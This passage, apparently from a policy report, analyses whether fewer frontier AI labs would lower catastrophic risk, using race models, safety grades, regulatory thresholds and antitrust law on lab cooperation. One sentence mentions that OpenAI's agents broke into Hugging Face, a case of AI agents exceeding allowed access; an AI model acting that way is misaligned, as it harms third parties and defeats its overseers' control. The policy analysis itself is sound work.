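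By contrast, Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper found that after England gave patients a choice of hospital in 2006, death rates fell more where hospitals had more competition. The government fixed the price of treatment, so hospitals had to compete for patients on quality, whereas frontier labs also compete on price and speed. In addition, the people harmed by an airline or a hospital are mostly its own customers, while a misused AI model mostly harms third parties. Competition is therefore likely to do less for frontier safety than it did for English patients.

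The effect of competition on safety may also differ between layers of the AI industry. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. So an authority could be right to want fierce competition between AI applications and still have reason to worry that model suppliers will invest too little in safety.

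### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

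A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins. Its safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

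Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the runner-up has 0.5, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, its score would be 0.4. The runner-up could then cut its own safety to 0.09, score 0.41 and win. It would have only a 9% chance of success, but losing is worth nothing to it. The leader foresees this, so it lowers its safety to 0.3 and scores 0.5, which the runner-up can't beat even with no precautions. The race therefore has a 70% chance of ending in disaster. If enmity were only 0.5, the runner-up would gain less from winning, and the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win.

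If *n* teams draw their capabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as more teams share the same range. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or *n*/(*n* + 1). The last column uses the same model with enmity at 0.5.

| Teams | Average lead | Disaster risk, enmity 1 | Disaster risk, enmity 0.5 |
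|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 82% |

Cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk from 5/6 to 2/3. Keeping all five teams but halving their enmity lowers it by almost exactly as much.

The effect on risk also depends on which teams leave. If five teams have capabilities of 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and enmity is 1, the leader's 1/6 lead gives a risk of 5/6. If the three weakest teams shut down, the lead and the risk stay the same. If only the runner-up shuts down, the lead doubles and the risk falls to 2/3. A policy that reduced the number of weaker labs would therefore sacrifice some competition without lowering the risk from the race.

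Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that more teams make the race more dangerous. Extra teams make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, their formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

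The model leaves out several things that restrain real companies. A reckless team pays no damages, and no customer prefers a safer product. The model also assumes a single winner, although several labs sell competing models today. The most important omission may be a regulator. If a regulator kept every team's safety at 0.9 or above, the risk would be at most 10%, whether there were two teams or fifty.

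In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it loses nothing by being slow. The third premise is therefore an assumption of the model, so the model can't be evidence for it.

### Would fewer rivals mean less pressure?

In most newer models, having more labs makes a race worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks). When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed. Consolidation can improve welfare, but only "in some environments".

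In an article from the authors' university (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. A competition authority would see this as a closed market with subsidies for the incumbents.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's model uses it to show how the incentives work, and he does not offer it as an estimate.

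In Gan's model, a lab will accept a month's delay only if the delay removes enough danger. The minimum reduction is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of leading, and *π* is the relative size of the prize for leading. With his baseline values, one more month must cut the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points before any of three labs will wait. The threshold is 0.25 points for a lab on its own, about 4.3 for two labs and about 16.3 for five.

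On these figures, having fewer labs reduces the risk a good deal, but other measures reduce it more. Requiring all three labs to follow a common limit on research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%, and removing the prize for leading would lower it to about 12%. In a milder scenario, the common limit would lower it from 25% to about 4%. A government could impose such a limit without closing any lab, but labs that agreed on one themselves would be subject to antitrust law.

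In the model, the race would also stop if every lab published its findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead. Gan warns that real labs publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Still, his result gives some reason to doubt that a safe industry has to be closed.

Limiting the frontier to two developers may not prevent a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game between two firms that can each race, slow down or pause as safety research catches up. Racing remains a possible equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can go.

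Foreign labs also complicate the safety case for accepting fewer developers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, puts the concentration index for frontier developers at around 490 in 2025, roughly the level for 20 developers with equal shares. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in its sample and American ones released 68. A US government that halved the number of American labs would have no control over the organisations that released the other 96. Many of those models may have been too far behind the leaders to put much competitive pressure on them, but then closing American labs of the same standard wouldn't have relieved much pressure either.

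### Would the remaining labs spend the slack on safety?

A lab with fewer competitors could spend longer testing its models, but it could also raise its profits, pay its staff more or buy more chips for the next model. Choi and colleagues work out that a monopolist would release a risky AI system at the best time for society only if the harm that falls on others divided by the harm the firm pays for equals the benefit to customers divided by the firm's profit.

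For example, suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and the firm would pay $1 billion of it. The first ratio is 9, because others would bear the remaining $9 billion. If customers gain twice as much from the product as the firm earns, the second ratio is only 2, so the monopolist gives the harm too little weight and tends to release too early. Its incentives would match if it had to pay a third of the damage, but the safety would then come from the liability rule rather than the monopoly.

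Competition can still strengthen a developer's incentive to release a system before knowing whether it is safe. For example, a system might have a 55% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 1 per period and an unsafe one costs its owner 1 in damages, so an early release loses 0.10 on average. If a perfect test will be ready by the next period, a single owner would wait for it. With two firms, whoever releases first keeps 80% of the later market instead of half, which gives each firm a reason to release before the test is ready.

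If the two systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, the head start is worth 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135, which is more than 0.10, so both firms release early. If the systems' faults are independent, the head start is worth only about 0.06, because the first firm is less likely to have a safe rival to get ahead of. Both firms might then wait, though each could still release early for fear that the other will.

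If tests are poor, a firm may instead hold back and let its rival take the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues suggest improving liability rules, reducing the first mover's advantage and making technologies less similar, with direct regulation where these measures are not enough.

Current safety practice gives the third premise only limited support. The Future of Life Institute panel scored nine companies on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

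| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

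The top three companies' grades average 2.3, and the other six companies' average about 0.75. By these grades, a market with only the top three would have better safety practices, which someone could use to argue for fewer labs. But those three compete closely, so strong rivalry evidently doesn't stop a lab from doing more on safety than others. Money doesn't guarantee safety work either, since Meta and Alibaba are among the world's richest companies and neither is in the top three. No company got a C or higher in "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI.

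The panel relied on public documents and a survey that only five of the companies answered, so a secretive lab may be more careful than its grade suggests. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) also reports large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Differences this wide suggest that which labs are at the frontier matters more than how many there are. Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, criticises all of the labs in his comment for the Future of Life Institute, saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

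### The dangers of relying on a few labs

Having fewer labs would make the world more dependent on each lab's judgement, but it could also lower the chance that any lab wrongly releases a dangerous model. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a catastrophic model is safe. If three labs decide independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% for one lab. This is a valid argument for concentration, because for some dangers one bad release is enough to cause a catastrophe.

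The advantage shrinks if the labs have the same blind spots. They train similar models on similar data and hire from the same small group of researchers, so the other two may well miss a flaw that one misses. In the extreme case, three labs are no more likely to make the mistake than one. Closing two of them then doesn't reduce the risk, and it leaves customers with no other frontier model to switch to if the remaining one fails.

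A lab without rivals might also become worse at judging its own work. In the example, its error rate would have to rise from 10% to more than 27% to cancel the benefit of having only one lab. That is a large increase, but outside scrutiny depends on having several labs. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which a monopolist can't arrange. An engineer who reports a danger can more easily find another job if a second lab exists. And when a lab tells a regulator that some precaution is impossible, the regulator can check whether a competitor already takes it.

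Concentrated power is a risk in itself. A company that alone controls the most capable AI could use it to dominate other industries, influence elections, or help a government escape the usual checks on its authority. This could happen even if the model did exactly what its owners wanted. The company could also become too important to discipline. If one lab served the army, the tax office and most large firms, a minister would hesitate to suspend its model even after a serious incident. If there were three labs, the minister could suspend one and ask its customers to use the others for a while.

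These replies apply most strongly to a monopoly, and less to a market that shrinks from six labs to four. Similarly, most of the benefit in the race models comes from removing the last rival. Modest concentration might therefore bring only modest benefits and harms, which is a weak reason to make entry harder.

### Can safety rules thin the field?

A democratic government is unlikely to close a lab simply because there are too many. Its safety rules are more likely to reduce the number of labs as a side effect, which is the risk the CMA and the French authority raised.

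The problem comes from fixed costs. Suppose a law requires tests, audits and security measures that cost every developer $20 million a year. The table shows the burden with and without an exemption for companies that earn less than $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million line |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% of revenue | Nothing |
| $499 million | 4% | Nothing |
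| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption protects the smallest firms but creates a sudden cost at the revenue threshold. A company with $499 million in revenue would lose money by earning another $2 million. Lawmakers can soften this by phasing in the duties.

The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that, from 1 January 2027, New York will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in revenue. The EU presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

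Revenue is a poor measure of the danger a company poses, although it is a good measure of what the company can afford. A law based only on revenue would not cover a new lab that could raise $3 billion from investors and train a frontier model before selling anything. Computing power tracks capability more closely, but it becomes a weaker guide as developers learn to get more from each operation. A fixed computing threshold can therefore miss an efficient model that is as dangerous as its larger predecessors.

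A threshold set in computing operations also covers smaller companies as chips improve. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, less than the $20 million compliance bill in the example. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, and the same bill adds 14%. The French authority's concern about smaller developers is therefore reasonable at the EU's threshold, but much less so for a company that spends billions on training.

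California's combination seems the most sensible of the three, because it can apply cheap duties to anyone who trains a very capable model and expensive ones only to those who can afford them. A government could also run the costly tests itself. If a public institute tested whether each frontier model could help someone make biological weapons, a small lab would get the same scrutiny as a large one without hiring its own biologists.

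Approval before release is harder to make fair, because waiting costs money too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in the US Congress that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of any advanced model. During a three-month review, an established lab could keep selling its previous model, but a newcomer with no product that spends $50 million a month would use up $150 million of its investors' money. A deadline for the regulator's decision would limit this loss if the regulator had enough staff to finish the tests in time.

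Safety rules that push labs out may push out the wrong ones. A fixed cost removes labs that are short of money, which are not necessarily the careless ones. These labs are also unlikely to be the leader's closest rivals, so the race model implies that their exit would hardly slow the others down. Safety rules will therefore probably not calm the race by reducing the number of labs. The good reason for such rules is that they make the labs they cover behave better.

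#### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules written or enforced in their own interest. Critics make this charge against the large labs that have asked for regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, compared the labs' calls to a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" companies set the industry's safety standards. An analyst quoted by the Associated Press likewise described the leading companies as building a wall or moat. Gomez also has an interest here, since Cohere competes with these labs and would benefit from lighter rules.

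Firms may also have a more innocent motive. In a UChicago Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita says they may support regulation because common constraints "reduce pressure to sacrifice safety" to keep up with rivals. A lab in a race might sincerely want to slow down but be unable to do so alone. A company may have both motives, fearing an accident while noticing that the rules would hurt its smaller competitors.

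Because motives are hard to prove, a claim of regulatory capture is better tested by looking at what the rule does. A law captured by large companies would burden small companies more than large ones. The $500 million thresholds in New York and California do the reverse and spare most challengers, which counts against the claim in those states.

Capture is a more serious danger in the technical details. Mills reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning an industry standards body, and that critics fear it will exclude open-source developers and smaller firms. If such a body defined an adequate safety test as one that needs 10,000 chips and access to the lab's own monitoring software, only a few companies could comply, though the law could still look neutral. Regulators can guard against this by writing the tests themselves, consulting smaller developers and accepting any method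 that detects the danger equally well.

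## Which safety cooperation between rival labs does competition law allow?

Rival labs can almost certainly warn each other about an attack, and they can probably test each other's models. An agreement to hold back a model that one of them wants to sell would be much harder to defend legally. The competition authorities' studies offer almost no guidance on these cases, so the answers have to come from general competition law and disputes in other industries.

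### How an American court decides

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a court looks first for an agreement between firms. A lab that delays a model on its own judgement has not made an agreement, even if its rivals then do the same. But an unwritten understanding that rivals reach in a meeting can count as an agreement.

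The court then decides how closely to examine the agreement. Price fixing, dividing up customers and limiting output are usually illegal per se, so the firms lose without a chance to show that their agreement did any good. Judges apply the rule of reason to most other agreements, in three steps:

1. The challenger shows that the agreement harms competition in a particular market, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation.
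2. The firms show that it also helps competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could make alone.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that a milder agreement would bring the same benefit, or that the harm is greater than the benefit.

The choice between the two tests often settles the case. If two labs agreed to delay a model and a judge treated the delay as a plain limit on output, the judge would not consider their evidence that the model was dangerous.

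### The engineers who would not quote a price

The leading American case on safety as a defence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who designed bridges, factories, airports and other structures. From 1964 its code of ethics forbade them to give clients price information for comparing engineers. Clients had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing the fee. If a client insisted on competing bids, the engineer had to try to change the client's mind and, if that failed, withdraw. The government sued in 1972.

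The society admitted the facts and defended the rule on grounds of safety. It argued that engineers who had to bid against each other would cut corners, since a careful design takes more time than a crude one, and that clients would hire the lowest bidder regardless of skill. The argument had some merit, because engineers' fees made up only about 5% of construction costs, and a client who saved a little on the fee could end up with a much more expensive or more dangerous building.

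The trial court never decided whether bidding had made any structure unsafe, and the Supreme Court held that it did not have to. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that the society's ban on bidding could protect the public only by keeping fees up, so the safety defence confirmed that the ban harmed competition. Under the rule of reason, a court judges how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for an industry, because Congress has already made that choice. Congress assumed that buyers get better terms on everything, including safety, when they are free to choose. One client might sensibly ignore price, but the society could not make that decision for every client in the country.

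Stevens also rejected any general exception for dangerous goods. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made, so such an exception would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. An industry that thinks it needs an exception has to ask Congress for it.

The argument that labs must agree to compete less because competition makes them test less has the same structure as the engineers' argument, and an American judge would probably recognize the similarity.

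The ruling left some room for narrower rules. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts had upheld marketing restrictions meant to protect the public if they did not harm competition and were reasonably tied to that purpose. In one case, Wella had barred a wholesaler from selling its professional hair products to the public. The engineers could also ask the trial court to allow a rule aimed only at deceptively low bids. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, agreed with the outcome but wanted to leave more flexibility for professional rules.

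### The European and British tests

Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition and may affect trade between member states. A concerted practice is looser than a contract. A single conversation can be enough if one lab tells another its launch date and the other takes it into account when planning its own launch. When an agreement has the object of restricting competition, as price fixing does, officials do not have to prove its effects.

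Unlike American firms facing a per se charge, European firms can defend even these agreements under Article 101(3). They must prove all four of its conditions:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Each restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. The firms still face competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

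Suppose four labs hire one outside company to test whether their models could help someone make a pathogen. Better testing is technical progress, customers get safer models, and the labs still compete on price and everything else their models do. But a clause barring the tester from working for a fifth lab would almost certainly fail the third condition, because the four labs could get their tests without it.

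Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 contains much the same prohibition for trade within the country, and section 9 has the same four conditions. Firms in both systems must judge for themselves whether they comply, and can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

### Whose safety counts?

Competition officials can treat a more reliable chatbot like any other improvement in quality. Lawyers disagree about whether protecting people who aren't the lab's customers, such as victims of misuse, can count as a benefit in its own right.

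American precedent is mostly against allowing rivals to justify restricting competition on safety grounds. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one contributor argues that the engineers' case arguably bars officials from weighing safety against harm to competition. The contributor adds that officials lack the expertise to do so and that advocates of other social causes would soon demand the same treatment. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient about frontier AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. The point about outsiders looks weak, because the engineers lost even though most victims of a bridge collapse never hired the engineer. The scale of the possible disaster is a better reason to treat AI differently.

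One precedent would help labs defend cooperation on safety. In 1993 a federal appeals court considered an agreement between MIT and the Ivy League universities not to outbid each other with financial aid, and told the trial judge to take account of their aim of making education affordable for poorer students. But in 2021, in a case about benefits for college athletes, the Supreme Court repeated that arguments for putting other social aims above competition should be made to Congress.

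European officials have been more open to the idea. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among most of Europe's washing machine makers to stop producing or importing their least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the benefit to society from lower pollution was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers, who would also save on electricity.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors let officials count benefits to the wider public only if the affected customers belong to that public and their own share of the benefits makes up for what they lose. The CMA's *Green Agreements Guidance*, from the same year, is less strict about agreements that fight climate change, letting officials count the benefits to everyone in the UK.

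A hypothetical example shows how much the method matters. A safety agreement between labs costs their customers €100 million and prevents €400 million in harm. Of that harm, €60 million would have hit customers directly through faulty products. The other €340 million would have fallen evenly on the whole population, 40% of whom are customers.

| What officials count | Benefit | Does it cover the €100 million cost? |
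|---|---|---|
| Product quality only | €60 million | No |
| Product quality plus the customers' share of the public benefit, as in the EU guidelines | €60 million + €136 million = €196 million | Yes |
| Everyone's benefit, as in the UK climate guidance | €400 million | Yes |

The EU method would suit frontier risk fairly well because it still protects customers from agreements that leave them worse off, and chatbot customers make up a large part of the public. The UK's more generous method does not currently extend to AI safety.

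European law also has a narrower exception for public-interest rules. In the *Wouters* case of 2002, the EU's Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule protected the proper practice of law. In 2023, in a case about a breakaway football league, the court limited this exception to agreements that do not restrict competition by their object. Labs that agreed to limit supply would therefore probably have to rely on Article 101(3).

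### Four kinds of cooperation

The table applies these tests to four arrangements, starting with the safest. In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses.

| Arrangement | Information that passes | Competition at risk | Useful safeguards | How sure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and threat reports | How an attack or failure happened | Very little, unless a report reveals plans or customers | A neutral go-between that removes launch dates and product plans | Very likely lawful |
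| Joint red-teaming | Access to models, test methods and results | A rival may learn how an unreleased model works | Testers who do no product work | Probably lawful for released models, less certain for others |
| Common evaluation standard | Test designs and scores | Small labs may be shut out, or all labs may stop trying to do better | An open process, and freedom to exceed the standard | Lawful if open and voluntary, risky if it excludes rivals |
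| Shared release threshold | Test results and release decisions | Customers may lose new models | A narrow trigger, an outside judge and an end date | Doubtful in the US, unsettled in the EU and UK |

#### Incident and threat reports

The Frontier Model Forum already runs an exchange of this kind. Amazon and Meta have joined its four founders. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information about weaknesses in models, threats, and capabilities that cause concern. Felstead points out that the public knows very little about how the exchange works.

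Reports about weaknesses and threats should rarely cause problems under competition law, but reports about capabilities need more care because they may reveal what a lab's next model can do.

Older guidance on information sharing doesn't fit safety cooperation between labs. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks the agencies to restore a "safety zone" from their 1996 policy on health care as a starting point. The zone covered surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data was more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any figure. Such rules work for wages because old averages reveal little about anyone's plans, but a warning about an attack is nearly useless after three months.

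Labs need a rule based on the subject of the information they share. The venture capital firm a16z (2026), which invests in AI start-ups, proposes a similar rule. It would protect exchanges about AI misuse and cybersecurity, while sharing plans for future prices, output and innovation would stay "highly suspect".

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Their caution makes sense because safety and commercial interests are hard to separate here. Distillation can produce a capable model without the original's safeguards, but the distiller may also be a cheaper competitor. The three labs can probably describe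 the warning signs to each other safely if each decides separately whom to block, but drawing up a common blacklist could expose them to a claim that they organised a boycott.

#### Joint red-teaming

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only public ones. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the labs may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Leaving them out limits the tests' usefulness, because the best time to find a dangerous fault is before the public can use the model.

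Labs can lower the risk of testing each other's unreleased models by using a "clean team", which merging companies use to handle each other's secrets. The testers would do no product work, report only safety findings, and stay away from competing projects for some months afterwards. An outside body such as METR could run the tests instead, so that neither lab sees the other's model.

Joint testing reduces competition very little as long as each lab decides for itself what to do with the results. If each lab also promises not to launch until the other is satisfied, each can veto the other's launch, and a court would judge the arrangement much more harshly.

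#### A common evaluation standard

A shared test lets customers compare models and saves each lab from developing its own. Two older cases show how such standards can go wrong.

American makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code, saying it was a fire hazard. Before the standards body's 1980 annual meeting, they recruited new members to vote against the proposal to allow plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), although the fire risk was a legitimate subject for debate. A large lab could do something similar by filling an evaluation committee with allies who vote for a test that open-weight models can't pass.

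In the other case, the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other technical cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank. Labs should likewise be able to agree on how to measure a danger, but agreeing not to exceed a minimum safety standard would harm both competition and safety.

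#### A shared release threshold

Labs could agree not to release any model that gives a novice real help in building a biological weapon. Felstead examines a similar proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pauses that begin when a model fails a safety test. The legal risk varies with its design:

- If each lab sets its own threshold and publishes it, there is no agreement and so little risk.
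- If the labs sign a contract with each other, a court may well condemn it per se as a limit on output.
- If each lab signs separately with the same auditor, the labs have a somewhat better case for the rule of reason. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, which looks like coordination.
- If a law sets the threshold, labs that obey it do not break antitrust law.

A commitment about release is milder than a pause in development because the labs can keep working, but the risk under American competition law is similar. The features that would make either commitment effective, such as notices, checks and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an agreement. Agreements to delay development raise further questions. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a case that may force a court to answer them.

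European law leaves more room for safety cooperation. If each lab would hold back a dangerous model only when its rivals did the same, a joint commitment could be indispensable. The labs would still have to explain why a less restrictive measure, such as releasing the model with the dangerous capability removed, would not be enough. A narrow threshold that leaves every other model on sale would also make it easier to meet the fourth condition, that the agreement must not eliminate competition.

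### Brundage, Felstead and the case for reform

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by researchers from AI labs, universities and think tanks, recommended that developers share red-teaming tools and information about incidents. An appendix noted that American courts had "consistently rejected" safety as a defence for anticompetitive behaviour, with the engineers' case as the main example. It added that collaboration was not always anticompetitive, and that labs with the right procedures could work together in ways that helped consumers. The report warned that collaboration could also slow progress or make products more alike, and said that labs should not use trustworthiness as a cover for harming consumers.

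In a 2025 paper, Felstead reaches a similar view of the law but puts more weight on uncertainty. He thinks most safety work, including cross-testing and incident reports, would survive a challenge. But a lab's lawyers may advise against even lawful work, because they can easily imagine the cost of a long case, while the benefit of a shared warning is spread across the industry. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue, as can the federal agencies, and private plaintiffs who win normally recover three times their losses.

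He also says that a safety purpose would not make every agreement between labs lawful. Two labs could not agree on a minimum price for their safest models to fund more testing, or agree that one would serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work.

Felstead proposes four changes:

1. Congress could extend the existing law on joint research to cover safety pauses. He would allow them only for specific dangers, for a limited time and under a transparent process that someone can review.
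2. Congress could exempt exchanges of information about frontier risks, as it has done for cyber threats. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would do this while letting the federal agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.
3. The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research, or promise to judge it under the rule of reason.
4. The Justice Department could invite labs to ask for its opinion on particular plans.

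His proposal for information sharing is the most convincing of these, because it removes a real doubt and leaves every lab free to compete. But it would need a tight definition of "frontier model risk", or a lab could describe almost any news about a competitor's model as a safety matter. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes a narrower bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that covers loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and data theft by Chinese companies.

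Some people doubt that labs need special treatment. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed an exemption, and one mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many of them would still welcome guidance from the agencies.

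### How labs can get an answer before they act

There is currently little American guidance on such cooperation. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024. According to American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026), the agencies told firms to consult the statutes and case law instead. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

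One safety zone in the old guidelines covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that this would have helped frontier labs much. Two labs working together might have qualified, but a project that included all six members of the Forum would have left few serious rivals outside it.

The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute has asked for a safe harbour for AI safety and security, and the Mercatus Center wants the agencies to judge joint safety testing under the rule of reason. State attorneys general, by contrast, oppose fixed safe harbours for information sharing and want officials to assess each exchange as a whole, according to the law firm Wiley's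 *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

#### Letters and opinions

Labs can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter without waiting for the guidelines. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention and does not bind states or private plaintiffs, but it would be valuable evidence that the labs acted in good faith.

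In a close precedent from 2014, the department gave a favourable answer to CyberPoint, a company planning a platform where firms could share reports of cyberattacks.

Felstead suggests that labs may not have asked because an unclear reply could leave them worse off. A slow answer is also of little use in an industry that releases new models every few months. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent requests about public health within seven days. They could make the same promise for AI safety without any new law.

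The FTC's commissioners and staff can both issue advisory opinions. A firm that discloses all the facts and relies in good faith on an opinion from the commissioners gets some protection against FTC action until the commissioners withdraw the opinion. Staff opinions give less protection, and neither kind stops anyone else from suing.

Competition officials sound willing to hear about safety cooperation between labs. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The easiest first request for labs to make would be to exchange incident reports, with a sample report attached.

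#### Research, standards and cyber threats

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research under the rule of reason, and firms that notify the government in time pay only actual damages instead of triple damages. The Act covers experiments, the testing of models and the exchange of research findings, but not agreements that restrict sales. Felstead notes that the rule-of-reason protection applies to labs that make or carry out a contract, so informal cooperation may fall outside it.

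The same law protects standards bodies that are open and balanced, decide by consensus and allow appeals. This protection does not extend to the companies that take part, so a lab that manipulated a vote, as the steel companies did, could still face triple damages.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law. The exemption should cover a report that hackers are trying to steal a model's parameters, but almost certainly not a report that a model gives good advice on growing a virus, because that danger is biological. Congress originally set the Act to expire in September 2025, so a lab relying on it has to check that a renewal covers the date of the exchange.

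#### Sustainability agreements as a model

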